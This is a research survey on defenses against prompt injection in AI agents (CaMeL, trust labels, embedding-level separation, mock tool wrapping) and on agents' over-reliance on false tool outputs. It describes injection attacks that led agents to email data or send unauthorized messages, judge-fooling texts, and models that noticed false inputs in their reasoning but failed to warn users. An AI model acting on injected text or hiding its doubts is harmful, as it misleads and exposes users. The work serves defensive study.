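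Labels can also disappear when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three CaMeL agents: one that searched a database, one that sent messages, and an orchestrator that instructed the other two. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague on Slack, but an attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. That instruction never reached the database agent's planner or the orchestrator's planner. The orchestrator then put the summary, which contained the attacker's text, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planner took the attacker's instruction as trusted and added the email.

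Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If a system has at least two CaMeL agents and at least one tool with untrusted output, some user request will let that output shape an agent's plan. The proof assumes only that users can ask for ordinary combinations of tools. Their fix splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and variables, which it cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

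Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and never with the fix. The 12.9% average comes almost entirely from two older models, GPT-4.1 at 36.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 24.6%. On industrial maintenance tasks, running each agent under CaMeL lowered the task success rate by 21.6 points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The fix lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two. The researchers left the security policies off throughout, so these drops come from planning ahead and splitting messages.

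### What *Composable Trust* proves

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, proves a narrower result by taking decisions about actions away from the model completely. Each channel has a fixed level of trust, with system instructions at the top, followed by the user, then documents, then web pages and tool returns. A value made from several inputs gets the lowest of their levels:

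trust(a combined with b) = min(trust(a), trust(b))

The monitor, which is ordinary code, applies this rule. It takes the task from the most trusted channel present and permits an action only if the inputs that control that action meet a set level of trust. Values keep their labels as they pass through intermediate steps, which did not happen between the CaMeL agents.

Shkolnikov checked 8,729 configurations of labeled inputs and found none in which an untrusted input changed the task or authorized an action. Combined inputs take the lowest trust level among them, so combining can never raise trust, and the result extends to inputs combined any number of times. The proof makes no assumptions about the model, which could even come from a hostile supplier, but it assumes that the operator, the component that labels incoming text, the monitor and the software that carries out actions are all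 sound. If an application labels a web page as a system instruction, the monitor will enforce the wrong rule. The monitor looks only at labels and cannot respond to a text's content, which makes the result less surprising, but the enumeration shows that the rules for combining labels leave no loophole.

The proof does not cover what the model writes, so to protect the answer, the system has the same model rewrite each untrusted input as plain factual statements before using it. The system then marks each input with its level of trust. With Gemma 4 26B, these steps increased the system's resistance to injected instructions from 27% to 94%, or 87% against attackers who adapted to it. In one failure, the system was asked for a summary but wrote a haiku, as the attacker had asked, though it took no unauthorized action.

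### Separation inside the network

The designs above leave the network itself unchanged, while others try to make it represent instructions and data differently. A standard language model first uses a table to replace each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "send" gets the same embedding in a user's request as on a web page. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) states this overlap as a lemma. The overlap alone does not make separation impossible, because later layers combine each token with its surroundings, including the role tag.

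*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second, learned list of numbers that depends on the token's role:

input to the network = embedding of the token + embedding of its role

Every token of a web page then carries a mark of its source, which the application assigns and the page's author cannot alter.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data tokens instead. They divide each embedding into pairs of numbers and turn every pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (-b, a). The rotation adds no learned parameters, and an existing model can adopt it with some further training. They trained several models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt and checked whether the model followed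 it only in the instruction part. ASIDE improved this score by 12 to 44 points over models with the usual markers, while role embeddings gave no consistent improvement. ASIDE also lowered the average success rate of attacks from 14.7% to 4.9% on one standard set of indirect injections, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, go further and replace the single stream of tokens with several parallel ones. At each step, the network reads one token from every input stream and writes one to every output stream. An extra embedding marks each token's stream. In two small models, indirect injections succeeded about 42% of the time with separate streams, compared with 76% and 81% in versions trained on the same data in one stream. When an attacker could keep trying to extract a secret, both designs failed more than 95% of the time. The researchers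 trained on very little data by current standards, so larger training runs might do better.

The label in these designs is built in, but the network still has to learn how to use it, so Zverev et al. and Su et al. can report lower attack rates but cannot guarantee protection. Both groups also tested simpler settings than an agent faces. Zverev et al. used single exchanges with one instruction and one block of data, and assumed that the application knows in advance which is which. That assumption fails when a user asks an agent to carry out the steps in a file.

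Edelman and colleagues note that the reports on role embeddings, separate streams and a related design that leaves gaps between messages did not test injections with forged special tokens. Their list does not include ASIDE. A forged marker on a web page would still carry the page's role embedding or arrive in the page's stream, so the network would have the information it needs to reject the forgery. It is unclear whether the network would use that information, since models that already receive real markers often accept imitations.

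### Wrapping text in a mock tool call

Most developers cannot change a model's embeddings, but they can choose which role to give a piece of text. Since the instruction hierarchy gives tool output the least authority, a developer might hope to quarantine suspicious text by presenting it as tool output. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, tested this approach on models acting as judges, which must read answers from people or programs that want a good score.

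Gros and Gleave used seven models and three tasks: marking math answers right or wrong, rating answers from 1 to 10, and choosing the better of two answers. In the wrapped version, the prompt presented the candidate's answer as the result of a call to a tool that didn't exist. Other versions put the answer in the user's message, and some added a warning not to trust it. For each combination, three attacking models searched for a text that would earn a good verdict without answering the question. Gros and Gleave then tried the best text from each search on 60 new questions.

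Wrapping made the judge clearly easier to fool in 29 of 60 comparisons and harder to fool in one. The other 30 were inconclusive. The effect was largest in the math task, where attacks succeeded at these average rates:

| Judge | User message | Mock tool | User message with warning | Mock tool with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
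| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

With GPT-5.4, a warning almost eliminated the attacks when the answer was in the user's message but made no difference when the answer came from the mock tool. Wrapping clearly helped only with Gemma 4, when both the wrapped and unwrapped versions carried a warning.

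Many of the successful texts stated that the answer had already been checked and matched the reference. Gros and Gleave suggest that models find such a statement more credible when it comes from a tool, because tools are usually right in training. That would fit the view that models learn to trust dependable inputs. But other successful texts contained orders, so false belief does not explain every case.

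The results varied widely between searches, and each attack had to work on every question. Most of the models also answered without extended reasoning. When Gros and Gleave replayed the math attacks on GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning turned on, wrapping no longer made the model easier to fool, although 27% of the attacks on the wrapped version still succeeded.

### Falsehoods from permitted tools

The main objection to built-in separation is that it limits what an attacker can make a model do but doesn't stop the model from believing whatever a permitted tool returns. Randori's only two failures happened this way. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. The agent followed its plan and did what the user asked. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's original evaluation included the same failure,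 which CaMeL's designers placed outside the attacks they meant to stop. Tracking could prevent it only by forbidding all payments based on files, including genuine ones.

Shkolnikov's results show the same division. When an attacker planted a false fact instead of an instruction, the full system kept it out of the answer 82% of the time, compared with 67% for the unprotected model, but the sample was too small to establish a difference. The system credited facts found only on the web to a web source in 92% of cases, so readers could at least see where a doubtful claim came from.

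Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that such cases limit every defense. Their example is an email asking for a travel refund, with a note that the head of the department has approved it. The note is a claim, not an instruction, so a rule against following outside instructions does not settle whether to pay. A system that ignores all outside claims will ignore real approvals too, but if its plan includes paying when the head has approved, a forged note can trigger the payment.

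Their proof uses two situations that look identical to the agent, one with a real approval and one with a forgery. The agent must pay with the same probability, p, in both, so it pays the forger with probability p and refuses the honest employee with probability 1 - p. No policy can reduce both errors at once. Better reasoning does not help, because the agent has no evidence that distinguishes the two situations. The proof does not show that such pairs always exist. Whether they do depends on what the agent can check, for instance by asking the user, consulting the department's records or verifying a digital signature.

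Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also showed how convincing a false claim can be. They had a model write and revise emails to an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had not authorized the assistant to send anything, but it sent a message in 96.7% of scenarios with the revised emails, compared with 0.67% with the originals. The most common trick was to quote a made-up earlier message from the user. CaMeL would have blocked these attacks if the user's request gave it no reason to plan a reply, so they are also evidence against relying on the model's judgment.

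Defenders of built-in separation can reply that it limits the damage from a false belief. For example, allowing an agent to pay only known suppliers, up to a set amount, limits the loss from a forged invoice. This works when the harm comes from an action that a rule can describe, but it does not help a user who asked a question and received a wrong answer. A reliability label on the tool return might help that user, if the model had learned to use it.

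## Is the reliance excessive, or what tools are for?

Developers give agents tools to supply what the models lack. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, six models answered about 53% of a set of factual questions correctly from memory, and 94% when a web search returned correct information. A tool that ran their code raised their accuracy on arithmetic from about 86% to 99.8%. An agent should normally trust tools this good, so if an attacker forges a tool's output and the agent repeats it, the answer is wrong but the agent's judgment may have been sound.

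A high rate of adopting false tool outputs therefore does not prove that an agent relies on its tools too much. Researchers have compared this rate with the agent's unaided answers, its score when it gets no evidence, and the weight that Bayes' rule gives to a source of stated accuracy.

### How often agents adopt false returns

An early study, *Tools Fail* (2024), gave a language model a broken calculator to see whether it could detect wrong outputs that came without an error message. *Agents' Overreliance* applied the idea to 14 models and three tools. The researchers started with correct tool outputs and changed only the content relevant to the answer.

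The web search experiment used 418 questions from FreshQA, a dataset that labels questions by how quickly their answers change. Agents wrote their own queries for a real search engine, and another model rewrote the results to support a wrong answer chosen in advance. Plausible wrong answers were real values that had once been right or were easy to confuse with the right one, such as a former German chancellor. Unrelated wrong answers were taken from other questions, so a result might name "11" as the chancellor. Invented wrong answers were made-up names or absurd numbers.

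The sub-agent, a second language model that handles delegated work, had to summarize papers and novels. The main agent could request a five-sentence summary of each document but never saw the text. The researchers either replaced a headline claim in the summary with a false one or added a false claim and left the rest unchanged. In one altered summary, the paper that introduced the transformer appeared to use convolution, an older technique, instead of attention.

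The code executor ran the agent's programs on 300 single-operation arithmetic problems. The researchers then scaled every number in the output up or down, by a factor of at most 2 in the mild version and between 2 and 101 in the severe one. They also flipped the sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the false content reached the agent and then appeared in its final answer. The override rate is the same share for items that the model had answered correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts.

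| False return | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search, plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search, invented answer | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search, answer to another question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent, claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent, claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor, mild error | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor, severe error | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Good judgment would produce some of this pattern. Agents adopted plausible errors more often than absurd ones. They also adopted false search results more often when the answer changes quickly, and false summaries more often when the paper had appeared after their training ended, both cases in which they had less reason to trust their own knowledge.

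But knowing the answer protected the models less than it should have. Plausible search results overrode more than half of correct answers even for facts that never change, where no recent event could have made the old answer wrong. All 14 models knew without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading altered search results, several named Albert II, a monkey that reached space but never orbited.

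A working code executor is almost never wrong, so a model that disagrees with one should usually suspect its own arithmetic. That justifies accepting a product that is 30% too large, but not a negative product of two positive numbers or a result that is wrong by a factor of 50, which a rough estimate would expose. In the mild version, agents adopted about half of the false outputs that kept the right sign, even on problems they could solve, which implies that they adopted somewhat under a fifth of those with the wrong sign. The wrong-sign adoptions and the 22.7% override rate for severe errors are better evidence of excessive reliance than the headline figure.

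Models also differed so much that heavy reliance cannot be necessary for using a tool well. Four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, yet mild errors in the tool's output led them to give up 49% to 60% of their correct answers. Muse Glimmer 30B did about as well unaided but gave up only 4.7%. Its accuracy gives no sign that it simply ignored the tool. It scored 93% without the tool, and the average for the six models in that test implies that it scored above 98% with correct outputs. But Muse gave up 59.1% of its correct answers when it received false search results, so a model's resistance to errors from one tool reveals little about its resistance to errors from another.

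### The same false output from a user

The researchers also gave six models the same false content in a user's message. The adoption rate changed little for search results (75.4% through the tool and 77.4% from the user) and summaries (39.0% and 36.7%), but for program outputs it fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. On problems the models could solve unaided, the override rate for program outputs fell from 39.4% to 0.2%. The adoption rate was similarly low, at 3.8%, when those outputs were placed under a heading that marked them as context.

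The models could evidently reject these numbers, and did so whenever the numbers came from a user. They may trust the tool channel itself more, but the conditions also differed in other ways. In the tool version, the agent could run code and the prompt told it to do so, while in the user version the output was already there. An agent that has delegated a calculation may not redo it, so the 40.2% could reflect how readily a model hands over a task as well as how much it trusts the result. Delegation doesn't fully explain the result, because some models wrote the correct value in their reasoning and still reported the false one.

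This would also explain why the channel mattered only for code. A model can check a sum by redoing it, but it can't check the results of a web search or the contents of a document it has never seen that way.

### When an override is reasonable

The highest override rate in *Agents' Overreliance*, 91.9%, is probably the least troubling. It comes from one of the more realistic tasks, in which agents answered multiple-choice questions about long documents using a report from a sub-agent that had read them. The researchers changed one decisive sentence in each report, and agents adopted the false answer 94.7% of the time.

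Without the report, however, the agents scored only 40.3%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. A question counted as known if the agent answered it correctly in at least two of three attempts, which random guessing would achieve on about 16% of questions. With a correct report, the agents scored 99.2%. They knew little about the answers and could not read the document, so believing the report was sensible.

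On other tasks, agents had more basis for judging what the tools returned. The override rate was 47.3% on questions that required several facts, and 21.4% on word problems with awkwardly large numbers, which the models solved 72.3% of the time unaided. When a task required an agent to look up a fact and then calculate with it, false returns from both tools cut accuracy from over 98% to 26.2% with a sub-agent and 19.8% with search. That is roughly what one would expect if the agent judged each false return independently, since accepting either one spoils the answer.

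Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, tried to state exactly when a tool deserves no weight. Let η be the log-odds a model gives to the correct answer before using the tool, and ν the log-odds that the tool's evidence would support. The model moves a fraction λ of the way from one to the other:

new log-odds = η + λ(ν - η)

They prove that if η is at least as high as the expected value of ν, the best choice is λ = 0, so a model that is already better informed than its tool should ignore the tool.

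This formula averages two complete opinions, whereas Bayes' rule adds the tool's evidence to the model's own. That is why the formula seems to contradict Bayes' rule, under which even a mediocre independent source shifts the odds a little. Averaging suits an agent that replaces its old view with a new one after reading a tool's output. An agent could not apply Zhao and colleagues' rule directly, because η is its confidence in the correct answer and it doesn't know which answer that is. They use the rule to analyze results after the fact.

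The study compared about 84,000 runs of Qwen3-Coder-30B with and without Python and Wikipedia. In 84% of them, the evidence from the tools supported the correct answer at least as strongly as the model already did. In this group, using the tools raised the probability of the correct answer by 22.7 percentage points on average and turned a right answer wrong in 0.5% of cases. In the other 16%, where the model alone favored the correct answer more strongly than the evidence did, the probability fell by 11.3 points on average and 15.2% of cases went from right to wrong. The average gain across both groups was about 17 points, so relying on the tools helped overall, although the model would have done better without them in the smaller group.

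Part of that damage is a statistical effect, because confidence tends to fall in cases selected for high initial confidence, whatever the tool does. To estimate how much, Zhao and colleagues randomly reassigned the observed changes among questions of the same dataset and similar difficulty. Confidence in the correct answer then dropped from above to below 50% in 10.2% of the cases where the model had started better informed than its tool, compared with 15.3% in the real data. About a third of the drops therefore need some other explanation, such as excessive deference.

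Some of these losses involve no false input. One question asked for the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85. The model gave 99% to the correct option, which listed both the number 98,770 and an equivalent expression. Python confirmed both, but the model then switched to an option with only the number because it seemed more direct. Human reviewers of 240 wrong answers from runs with tools attributed 15% to the model misinterpreting correct evidence.

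Another experiment kept a misleading clue fixed and changed only its presentation. Averaged over three models, the clue overturned the answer 49.8% of the time when it appeared as tool output, 69.2% when the prompt framed it as part of a reflection step, and 19.1% when it appeared as tool output with an explicit limit on its authority. The rates are high by design, because the researchers picked cases in which a tool had already misled a confident model. The evidence was identical each time, so at least some of these responses were out of proportion to it.

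### False evidence compared with no evidence

An agent that scores lower when its tool returns false results might still do no better without the tool. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Don't Blindly Trust It*. They varied only whether each call returned correct evidence, no evidence or misleading evidence, and kept the agent's instructions, available actions and step limit the same.

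Their main task was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page. They scored it by F1, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. They also used FEVER, a fact-checking task, and a set of math word problems with a calculator, both scored by accuracy.

| Model and task | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
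| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FEVER | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FEVER | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

In every row, misleading evidence left the agent worse off than no evidence. The last column is a calculation from the other three, and puts a figure on the defense of reliance. If a share f of an agent's tasks returns only misleading evidence and the rest return correct evidence, the agent does as well with the tool as without it when

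f = (correct - none) / (correct - misleading)

GPT-4o would gain from searching as long as no more than about a fifth of its tasks went completely bad. Llama-3.1-8B, which knows few of the HotpotQA answers, would gain unless nearly all of its tasks did. So at ordinary error rates, these agents were right to use their tools, except on questions that an attacker had singled out.

The low scores in the HotpotQA rows are not all due to false belief. In the misleading condition, Zhang and colleagues returned paragraphs from pages other than the one requested, and these paragraphs did not suggest any particular wrong answer. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 allowed steps. An agent that distrusted the pages and kept searching would also run out of steps and score close to zero. Its mistake would be failing to fall back on what it knew, which is a kind of dependence on the tool but not excessive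 belief in it.

Two variations come closer to testing belief. When searches returned only related pages that lacked the needed facts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still well below the 22.3 it scored with no evidence. In the calculator test, the tool's answers were off by roughly 10%, and it repeated the same wrong value whenever the agent asked again. Qwen solved 52% of problems with no calculator output and 14% with false output. The agent did worse because it had a specific false number to use, though this pilot had only 100 problems.

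A weak search tool does not explain the pattern. When the researchers replaced it with one that reliably returned the right pages, Qwen's score with correct evidence rose to 54.9, while its scores with no evidence and with misleading evidence hardly changed.

If false evidence is worse than none, rejecting it should help, but only as far as the agent's own knowledge allows. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that sampled the result of each search twice and discarded it when the two versions shared too few words. With 70% of returns corrupted, the filter let no false returns through. It raised Qwen's F1 by only 5.9 points and lowered Llama's by 4.8. Among the 60 questions that Qwen could answer with no evidence, its success rate rose by 50 points. Among the other 240, it fell by 5.4 points, a difference that chance could explain. (The filter worked because the simulated errors were inconsistent.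 An attacker who returned the same forgery both times would get past it.)

How much skepticism helps an agent depends on what it can do after rejecting a tool's output. An agent that knows nothing about a question gains little from recognizing that a search result is false, unless it can look elsewhere or tell the user that it doesn't know.

### Reliance when the accuracy is stated

In every comparison so far, the agent had to guess how reliable its tool was, which could excuse its reliance. Guo and colleagues removed that uncertainty by putting the source's accuracy in the prompt. They told two small models which option an independent predictor had chosen, how often it was right, and that when wrong it was equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. For each of 200 questions per model, they kept the named option fixed and varied only the stated accuracy.

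| Stated accuracy | Shift under Bayes' rule | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit below zero | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | -1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |
| 99% | +5.69 | +4.31 | +1.95 |

When a source's stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, Bayes' rule requires the log-odds shift toward its answer to rise by 5.89. The shift rose by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models moved toward the source's answer even when the prompt described the source as never right, which rules that answer out.

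The models trusted some sources too much and others too little. Gemma gave too much weight to sources with an accuracy of 50% or less and too little to those at 75% and above. Qwen's response was too strong below 95%, about right at 95%, and too weak at 99%, though the shortfall at 99% may be partly an artifact because 200 samples per question cannot register very large shifts. The models reacted mostly to someone having named an answer and only weakly to the source's accuracy, which should have determined how much weight the answer got.

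When the hint stated that a professor thought the answer was *not* a given option, the log-odds of that option fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma, so the models were not simply drawn to any answer the prompt mentioned. They responded correctly to a direct denial of an answer but failed to infer that an answer was wrong from its source's record of being wrong.

Describing the source as malicious reduced the models' reliance on the hint more than giving a low accuracy did, but did not eliminate it. When Guo and colleagues attributed the hint to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the average shift was still +0.44 in both models, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6. The shifts were +2.40 and +2.08 when the hint came from a dog. The effect varied widely between questions, and the models sometimes moved away from the suggestion. When they followed it, they sometimes treated it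 as an instruction, so some of the shift may come from obeying the suggestion rather than believing it.

When the researchers placed an ordinary hint inside a mock web excerpt and warned that the excerpt was untrusted, the shift shrank by 1.0 to 2.0 but remained between 1.0 and 2.1. A rational reader might give an untrusted excerpt some weight, so this result is less clear evidence of excessive reliance than the one for stated accuracy.

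These tests are the most direct evidence that reliance is excessive, because Bayes' rule gives a definite correct answer, but they used the smallest models. A related result suggests that the insensitivity extends to larger models. In *Agents' Overreliance*, six models, most of them far larger, received search results with a numerical reliability label and an instruction to consider it. Raising the label from 0.10 to 0.95 increased the adoption of false answers only from 71.5% to 73.7%.

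### False environments

An attacker who controls a tool can give an agent a consistent set of false evidence rather than just one false answer. For *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built software that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. The agents could check the results for consistency or express doubt, but they could not consult any other source.

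In one set of experiments, five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used retrieved passages to judge whether claims were true. With no false passages, their error rate was 7.9%. When one of the ten passages was false, 40.2% of their verdicts were wrong, excluding cases where they declined to answer. The figure was 55.8% with three false passages and 57.9% with five, so the first false passage accounted for most of the increase. Whether one passage in ten should have counted for so much depends on how many of the other nine addressed the claim. Passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled the models more often (54.8%) than formal academic ones (42.4%) or rumors (36.9%).

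Another set of experiments tested actions instead of beliefs. Agents followed references through a network of real scientific papers, to which the researchers had added fake papers that cited each other in a loop. On average, agents entered the loop in 59.1% of runs, and those that did spent about 55% of their paper retrievals on fakes. A research assistant should follow references that look genuine, so entering a convincing loop is weak evidence of excessive reliance. Loops of crude fakes, with made-up journals and suspicious details, are a better test. GPT-4o still entered 52.4% of these, compared with 96.7% of the convincing ones.

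A low rate can also mislead in the other direction. An agent that barely uses a tool will rarely be deceived by it, which can look like caution, but it also gets little benefit from the tool. Llama 3 70B entered the loop in only 5.6% of runs, but it retrieved a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of 450 runs, and it entered the loop in 7 of those 8. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 25.3% to 50.9% when Zhan and colleagues counted only the runs in which it had used its tools properly.

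Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false passages and avoiding loops are separate abilities, and that strength in one often goes with weakness in the other. Their classifiers support the first conclusion, since features that predicted one kind of failure predicted the other only slightly better than chance. The trade-off is harder to see in their results, because among agents that used their tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best against both attacks and Qwen2.5 72B was at or near the bottom on both.

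### Why agents recover in some experiments

Other results look far more reassuring. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, started with HotpotQA runs in which an agent had answered correctly. The researchers replaced one important tool output with a faulty one, then let the agent continue with tools that worked normally. Across three models and six kinds of fault, 87.5% of the judged runs still ended with the right answer. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of runs, depending on the fault, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%.

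On the same set of questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 4.7 in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Most of that contrast comes from how much correct information the agents could still find. When Zhang and colleagues made only the first search misleading, Qwen scored 39.1, which is 87% of the 44.8 it scored with correct evidence throughout. Every run in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* had succeeded before the researchers interfered, so its figures are relative to a perfect score, and the two studies' results are close when both are measured against performance without interference.

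Evidence from images fits the same pattern. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that use tools to analyze pictures. The wrong outputs were the tools' ordinary mistakes, and the agent could still see the picture. In 309 cases, an agent had the right answer before it received a wrong tool output, and in 43 of those (13.9%) it switched to a wrong answer.

| Experiment | False input | Evidence left to correct it | Success kept |
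|---|---|---|---|
| *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* | One return | Later honest returns | 87.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, first search only | First return | Later honest returns | 87% |
| *ToolGate* | One return | The picture | 86% |
| *Agents' Overreliance*, plausible search results | Every return about the answer | Memory | at most 44% |
| Zhang and colleagues, related but wrong pages | Every return | Memory | 21% |

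The top three figures are close partly by luck, since the models, tasks and scoring all differ, but the gap between them and the bottom two is too wide to be explained by luck. Agents usually recovered when they got fresh evidence from their environment against the false return, and usually did not when the only contrary evidence was their own memory.

Other differences between the designs have the same effect. Starting from successful runs selects questions that the agent can handle. A run also counts as a recovery whenever the agent reaches the right answer, even if it ignored the faulty output or never needed it, whereas the adoption rate records whether the false value appears in the answer. Model strength matters too. In a further test by Zhang and colleagues, corrupting only the first search result caused a large share of Qwen2.5-7B's total losses but did little harm to GPT-4o. That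 is hard to reconcile with Qwen's score of 39.1 after one misleading search, unless the kind of false page makes a big difference.

These recovery rates are evidence against the idea that agents trust tool returns without limit, since an agent that did would have no reason to change its mind after the second return. An attacker who can forge only one return will often fail if the agent keeps searching and finds honest pages. The attack is more likely to succeed if the attacker controls the tool, or every page that answers a particular question, because the agent then has only its memory to rely on, and most of the agents in these experiments gave their memory too little weight.

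## Do models notice false inputs and use them anyway?

An agent that drops a correct answer for a false one from a tool may not have noticed anything wrong, or it may have noticed and deferred to the tool anyway. The first failure requires better detection of false inputs. Better detection alone would not fix the second, because the model already overrides its doubts, so it needs to give them more weight when deciding whether to follow the tool.

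The explanations of over-trust imply different answers about whether a model notices a false input. If role confusion is the cause, the model has mistaken who is speaking and sees nothing to object to. If training taught it to rely heavily on tools, it could notice a conflict and still use the tool's output. A model that pursues reward might repeat a claim it has reason to doubt because it expects the grader to accept the claim. Safeguards outside the model cannot stop it from passing on a false fact, so it matters whether the model noticed the error and could have warned its user.

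### Doubts that never reach the user

The 14 models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* often called their tools more times when the returns were false than when they were correct. With the code executor, nearly every model did so. Calling again could not settle the matter, because the researchers applied the same error each time. An agent that reran its program got the same wrong number, which might reasonably have weakened its doubts. (It could have exposed the fault by printing a number it already knew, since the software scaled every number in the output.)

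The researchers also examined the reasoning of six models in runs where the agent had adopted a plausible false search result or a mild calculation error. A judge model read the reasoning that preceded the final answer, but not the answer itself. It marked whether the agent had called the returned result wrong, suspicious or inconsistent, and whether the agent had mentioned the correct value.

| Model | Code: conflict | Code: correct value | Search: conflict | Search: correct value |
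|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B (thinking) | 87.9% | 73.0% | 49.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 96.0% | 64.2% | 59.3% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 13.8% | 0.4% | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.1% | 0.8% | 14.6% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs | 62.8% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs | 18.1% | 19.0% |

The Qwen models provide the best evidence because they expose their full reasoning. The smaller one mentioned a conflict in its reasoning in 312 of 355 code runs and warned the user in none. The larger one mentioned a conflict in 166 of 173 and warned the user in 12. OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the low GPT figures could mean that the models rarely noticed conflicts or that the summaries left them out.

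The conflict figures are probably somewhat too high, because the judge also counted complaints about formatting and rounding. When people checked a sample of search runs, they disagreed with about one in six of its conflict labels. Mentions of the correct value are stronger evidence that a model noticed the false input, although the judge counted them even when the model then rejected that value.

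The 14 models warned the user in only 1,085 (4.2%) of the 25,659 answers in which they adopted false search results or program outputs. Two-thirds of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer 30B, which warned in 53.3% of the search runs where it adopted the false answer. The other 13 models warned in 1.5% of such answers. Yet Muse gave up more than half of its correct answers when shown plausible false search results, so a model that discloses its doubts can still fail to act on them.

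Models notice a falsehood less often when it is hard to check. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) took exam questions that five frontier models reliably answered correctly and had a language model write documents supporting a plausible wrong answer. When they gave the models these documents and others from two existing datasets, only about a third of responses flagged the conflict. In the most common failure, which they call "silent adoption", the model followed the document without any sign of noticing the conflict. Gemini and two open models mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, while Claude did the opposite.

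Models that flagged the conflict to the user were much more likely to keep their own answer. This suggests that noticing the conflict helps, but rejecting a document could also lead a model to flag the conflict in order to explain its answer.

In a second experiment, the models had to use the false document for a practical task, such as drafting a leaflet. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones. The Qwen models' high rates on arithmetic therefore probably depend on how easy sums are to check. The five models also differed in how they handled the documents they flagged. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused.

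### What a probe can and cannot show

A model's activations may contain information that does not appear in its reasoning. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* tested this on Qwen3 30B, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 4 31B by recording their activations just after the first output from the code executor. The researchers used only runs in which the model accepted the returned value, and trained a probe on the activations to tell whether that value was correct or false. Because the model accepted the value in every run, the probe could not succeed by detecting a decision to reject it.

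A probe's AUROC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false return as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The probes scored 0.997 for Qwen, 0.993 for GPT-OSS and 1.000 for Gemma. An unexpected minus sign is unlikely to explain these scores, at least for Gemma, which adopted none of the mild errors with the wrong sign. Other surface traces, such as an unusual number of digits, might have helped the probes.

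The probe scores show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A probe can combine weak signals from thousands of activations in a way that the network's later layers never do.

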